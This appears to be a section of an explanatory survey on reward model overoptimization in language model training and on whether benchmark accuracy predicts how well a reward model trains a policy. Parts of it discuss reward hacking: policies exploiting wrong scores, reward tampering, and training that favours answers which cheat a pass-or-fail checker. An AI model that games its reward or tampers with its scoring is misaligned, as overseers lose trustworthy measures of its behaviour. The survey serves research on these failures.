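Whether a more capable policy does more harm seems to depend on the task. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and the larger policy did not overoptimize more. In the traffic simulator, larger agents found a strategy that smaller ones had missed. A language model that can already write nearly any kind of answer may be less likely to discover new strategies when made larger.

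### Is the scorer or the optimizer at fault?

When a policy gets high scores for bad answers, some of the scores are wrong. But bad behavior alone doesn't prove that the reward model is at fault, because the policy may not have learned to maximize its reward. Leike and colleagues call the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it appears to be maximizing the "reward-result gap". They also distinguish reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a wrong score, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that produces the score. Better labels can fix reward gaming, but tampering may require more secure software.

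Comparing the learned reward with the reference reward helps separate these cases. If both stay low, training failed to optimize the learned reward. If the learned reward rises while the reference reward falls, as in the three Atari games, the agent is optimizing the learned reward successfully, but that reward is wrong.

The optimizer can make a difference even between answers with equal scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training with a fixed pass-or-fail checker. It derives conditions under which training favors answers that cheat the checker over correct answers with the same reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified form of policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes proximal policy optimization. In the simplest case, the push that training gives an answer is

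probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

If the policy writes a cheating answer 10% of the time and a correct one 1% of the time, and both pass, training reinforces the cheating answer ten times as much. In the exact solution of KL-penalized training, however, two answers with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other as before training.

The same formula shows how a wrong score can help. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer (worth 0) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (worth 0.6) 50% of the time, and an excellent one (worth 1) 1% of the time. The average is 0.31. With correct scores, the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145, about 21 times the push on the excellent one. The policy soon writes mostly mediocre answers and can keep doing so for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer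 becomes more common.

With best-of-4, the same mistake does harm. Few sets of four contain the excellent answer, and in the others the reward model no longer separates mediocre answers from bad ones. The average reference reward drops from 0.58 to 0.33. So a developer can't tell whether this error is harmful or beneficial without knowing how the scores will be used.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently rare answers hardly affect training over a limited time. The longer training lasts, the exponentially rarer those answers have to be. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which KL-penalized training made a rare bad answer common, because that calculation describes the end point of training. The analysis by Shang and colleagues assumes a simple policy, a single prompt and exact updates, so it shows what can happen but not how often it does.

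Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters directly on preference pairs. As they allowed more KL divergence, win rates rose and then fell, and the curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning fit the results well. When the KL limit was loose, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. Direct preference optimization, which keeps rewarding larger margins, overoptimized more than a method that aims for a fixed margin, although both used the same labels.

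Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute such failures to three interacting causes: a score compresses many human goals into one number, strong optimization finds answers for which that number is misleading, and repeated training can adapt the policy and the scorer to each other's blind spots. This explains why improving either the policy or the scorer can help, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from each.

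The share of the harm that comes from the reward model can change during a single training run. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one policy was trained with a judge that had learned from reference labels, and another with an untrained judge. The first policy reached a rating of 803 under the reference model, higher than the second ever did, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the second stood at 542. Which judge produced the better policy therefore depended on when training stopped.

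## Does high benchmark accuracy show that a reward model is good?

Training a policy against every candidate reward model would show which one works best, but it costs too much, so developers usually compare the candidates on a benchmark. A benchmark is an audit distribution with labels that record which answers are better. Accuracy is the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right. Measuring it requires only these labels, whereas EPIC and STARC require a reference reward for every answer.

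This practice assumes that a reward model with high accuracy will produce a good policy. Several groups have tested this assumption by optimizing policies against reward models and comparing the results with the reward models' benchmark scores.

### How benchmarks score reward models

RewardBench (2024) gives a reward model two answers to a prompt and counts how often it scores the better one higher, so guessing gives 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), puts one correct answer beside three wrong ones in most categories, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%.

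Using four answers instead of two lowers accuracy even if the prompts are no harder. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer above a given wrong answer 90% of the time. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, it scores the correct answer above all three wrong answers only about 78% of the time. Leading models lost 20 points or more between the two benchmarks, so the new prompts are probably harder too. About 70% of them are unpublished questions from real users, which are unlikely to be in reward models' training data.

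The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six categories. The last column of the table shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the paper's comparison.

| Category | What a correct answer does | Who decided which answers are correct | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | Two language models that had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | Obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then the researchers | 66.3% |
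| Math | Reaches the right result | A majority vote among language models' solutions, then the researchers | 77.6% |
| Safety | Refuses or complies as appropriate | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then the researchers | 96.7% |
| Focus | Answers the question the user asked | No one case by case, because the wrong answers respond to altered prompts | 98.4% |
| Ties | Gives one of several correct answers | The researchers | 81.2% |

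The "ties" category also tests the margins between scores. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them all above any wrong answer. To get full credit, the model must also leave a larger gap between correct and wrong answers than between the best- and worst-scoring correct ones.

The top model's average is 84.1%, and a model from the same series still led the public leaderboard when Fein and colleagues ran their bias tests in 2026. The average can hide differences that matter to a developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5% but scored 89.8% on math, 12 points more than the overall leader. Scores from different studies may also not be comparable. *R-Align* (2026) reports 87.9% for the judge Qwen3-14B on RewardBench 2, but the judge apparently compared two answers at a time.

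*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists other, more specialized benchmarks for long documents, mathematical reasoning and answers about images. All of these benchmarks can miss faults that their prompts don't cover, which is how a reward model that preferred harmful medical advice could still score well on RewardBench 2.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the reference for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. They optimized Llama 3 8B against each reward model by best-of-1,280 sampling and by proximal policy optimization without a KL penalty.

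They measured the result with the normalized drop ratio. If J is again a policy's average reference reward, then

ratio = (J(policy optimized for the tested reward) − J(starting policy)) / (J(policy optimized for the reference) − J(starting policy))

Suppose the starting policy averages 2, optimizing for the reference raises this to 6, and optimizing for the tested reward model raises it to 5. The ratio is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. Despite the name, higher is better. A ratio of 1 means that optimizing for the tested reward model worked as well as optimizing for the reference, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse than before.

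The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

If the reward models' errors were purely random, accuracy would be enough. Let V and E again be the variances of the reference reward and the error, both normally distributed. The real share of a gain in score then depends only on pairwise accuracy:

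V / (V + E) = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is. Wen and colleagues calculated this curve numerically and found reward models that didn't follow it. The reference reward hardly ever fell as best-of-n drew more answers when the reference was the model trained on unflipped labels. It fell for nearly all of the tested models when the reference was another model, so some of the tested models' errors must have been systematic.

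The choice of test pairs mattered too. For best-of-n on math prompts, accuracy on math pairs correlated at 0.61 with the ratio, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on coding pairs. Matching the subject gave no similar benefit in reinforcement learning. The most informative pairs there contrasted a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards very good answers. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and bad answers were more informative.

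Adding answers to each prompt improved the prediction slightly. With one pair of answers per prompt, accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratio for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. With five answers, which form ten pairs, the correlation was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for reinforcement learning. When the researchers fixed the total number of answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. When they fixed the number of comparisons instead, extra answers per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but did not clearly help for reinforcement learning.

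They also tried expected calibration error on the same answers, and it predicted almost nothing, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. All of these figures are rough. In a later comparison of KL penalties with the same reward models, the correlation for reinforcement learning without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61.

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0, 1 and 2. Both rank the answers perfectly. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, the push on the best answer (its probability times its lead over the average score) is

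first reward model: 1/3 × (0.51 − 0.50) = 0.0033

second reward model: 1/3 × (2 − 1) = 0.33

With the same small step size and no KL penalty, the policy needs 100 times as many steps to learn the same thing from the first reward model.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe this with the reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's average score for the prompt. It is 0.00007 for the first reward model and 0.67 for the second. They prove that the time training needs to raise any reward by a given amount, including the reference reward, is at least proportional to

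1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variances in the example differ by a factor of 10,000, so this minimum differs by a factor of about 22. The minimum is only a lower limit, and the actual difference is a factor of 100.

The second set of scores in the example is the first with 0.49 subtracted and the result multiplied by 100, so a developer could fix the problem by rescaling the scores or taking larger steps. The usual form of GRPO already divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. But the two reward models can differ in more than scale once their scores for other answers are considered. Suppose both also give −10 to a nonsense answer that the policy never writes. Their overall ranges are now similar, but nearly all of the first model's range lies between the nonsense answer and the others, with almost none between the answers that the policy actually writes. Razin and colleagues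 put all rewards on a common scale in their experiments for this reason.

They also prove that the reference reward can rise arbitrarily slowly when training uses a perfectly accurate reward model, yet rise quickly with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model scores a single good answer far above the rest and ranks the others in reverse order. As long as the policy sometimes writes the good answer, training makes it more common. The proof assumes a simple policy that can adjust the probability of each answer separately. It covers only how fast the reference reward rises, so an inaccurate reward model may still do harm if training continues for long enough.

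The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a public reward model as the reference. They trained five reward models on its labels and made a sixth by compressing the reference scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five learned models. The learned models correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers, yet training on some of them raised the reference reward much faster than training on the sixth. For about the first two passes through the prompts, training on one learned model worked better than training on the reference itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

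After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in reference reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on other models' answers. These negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison included only six reward models and the perfectly accurate one had the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

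Accuracy also counts mistakes that make no difference to training. Suppose a reward model puts two bad answers in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average. Training makes both rarer, so the mistake is usually harmless. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that account for how much each mistake would harm a particular policy. These usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

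### Why the best teacher depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, one with a diagram and one with an analogy. One reward model gives 1 to the diagram and 0 to everything else, and another gives 1 to the analogy and 0 to everything else. For a policy that draws the diagram 10% of the time and uses the analogy once in 100,000 answers, the variances are

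diagram reward: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

analogy reward: 0.00001 × 0.99999 ≈ 0.00001

This policy learns quickly from the diagram reward and hardly at all from the analogy reward, while the reverse is true for a policy with the opposite tendencies. A leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't show that how well a policy learns from a reward model depends on the policy.

Razin and colleagues found the same dependence with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Different models raised the reference reward most for different starting policies. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in reference reward.

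Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in both uses. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones answered correctly so often that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for a stronger policy.

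The researchers also trained this policy with 17 of their reward models. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers treat them as separate lineages because different developers fine-tuned them.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu lineage | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
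| Three deliberately poor ones from the Tulu lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu lineage, trained only on a different set of prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from the Llama Instruct lineage | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

The policy scored 54.1 before reinforcement learning. The three Llama Instruct reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but training with them barely improved the policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made no visible difference, since the policy reached 60.2 with the lowest-scoring one and 59.8 with the highest-scoring one. The Llama Instruct models also did well on the original RewardBench and three other tests, so switching benchmarks wouldn't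 have helped.

The experiment used only three models and doesn't explain why lineage matters. The researchers repeated the training with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model or its relatives somewhat higher than other reward models do. That tendency alone doesn't explain the gap, since all the answers a reward model scores during training come from the same policy.

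### A test with 12,190 human votes

Another language model or reward model often judges the trained policies in such studies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the policies instead. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, consists of 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users and 2,555 prompts, each with a checkable solution and 32 answers.

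The researchers had nine well-known reward models pick better and worse responses among Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers to 8,000 prompts. They then used direct preference optimization to fine-tune a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. Chatbot Arena users compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written which, casting 12,190 votes in six days. The best copy scored 38 points above the original on the site's Elo-style scale, which means it would win about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

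Accuracy on the earlier human votes predicted this ranking best, with a reported correlation of 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it. A reward model's ability to order 20 language models by overall quality barely predicted the ranking. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that, on difficult prompts, one Skywork model had a rank correlation of 0.95 with voters' ordering of the 20 models but agreed with only 57% of individual votes. The copy trained on its choices was among the four that fell below the original.

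With nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many metrics on the same nine models, and the metric that does best in such a comparison tends to look better than it is. The test favored the human-vote metric, because Chatbot Arena users supplied the benchmark's labels, most of the training prompts and the final verdicts.

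Those users also have tastes that a developer may not want to reward. On the difficult prompts, the baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently just picks the longer answer, matched 59.8% of the votes, a higher share than five trained reward models matched. On the pairs with checkable solutions, its accuracy averaged only 46%. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for style, the human-vote metrics became slightly less predictive, but the correctness metrics did not.

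### Accuracy for one particular user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences. The researchers started with 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area. When the researchers gave it the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

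The lower figure is partly due to missing information, because the main test gave reward models only the question and the answers, and nothing about what the particular user wanted. They could still score above 50% because the preferred answers were also somewhat better in general. Human annotators rated those answers 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale for factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

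The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 and for reinforcement learning with a small policy, and had a language model judge the answers against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judge's ratings was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalized benchmarks. The researchers call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but six models in random order would give a correlation of 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. The least accurate reward model, which was right only 49% to 59% of the time, came second in both uses.

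### Why the studies reach different verdicts

| Study | Quantity measured | Reference | Source of the answers | Downstream check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Mainly choosing the correct answer among four | Programs, language models and the researchers | Mostly a pool of 20 language models | Best-of-16 with 113 reward models, reinforcement learning with 17 |
| Frick and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy and 11 other metrics | Users' votes and checkable solutions | 20 language models for the votes, 4 for the solutions | Direct preference optimization with 9 reward models, judged by users |
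| Ma and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | Each user's list of points | Gemini 3 Flash | Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning with 6 reward models |
| Wen and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy and other metrics | Each of ten reward models in turn | RewardBench and several language models | Best-of-1,280 and reinforcement learning with 10 reward models |
| Razin and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy and reward variance | A public reward model | The policy and an existing dataset | Reinforcement learning with 7 rewards, then with 4 public reward models |

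Much of the disagreement comes from the algorithm used with the reward model. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The direct preference optimization in Frick and colleagues' experiment also used only the order, because each reward model only picked the better and worse answers. Small margins between the scores of a policy's answers would not have hurt a reward model there. Their finding that accuracy predicts best is therefore compatible with the result of Razin and colleagues, who studied training that also depends on the margins.

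The correlation also depends on which reward models are compared. A high correlation is easy to get when some of the models are very bad, like those trained on flipped labels. Among good models, the differences are small, and factors that the benchmark doesn't measure can outweigh them. *R-Align* used two judges with similar benchmark scores to train separate copies of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on other tests while the second collapsed.

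The benchmark and the final test can also differ in their references and prompts. We shouldn't expect a benchmark based on checkable solutions to predict votes that partly favor longer responses, and a good score on coding is weak evidence of a policy's results in math. The high correlations appeared mostly where the benchmark and the final test had a similar reference or similar prompts, so a developer with a different goal can't count on them.

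A developer can therefore use a suitable benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend using the top model's data and training method on a base model from the policy's own lineage. The developer can then sample answers from the policy, label some of them, and check the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores before starting a full training run. These checks cover only the starting policy, whose answers will change during training.
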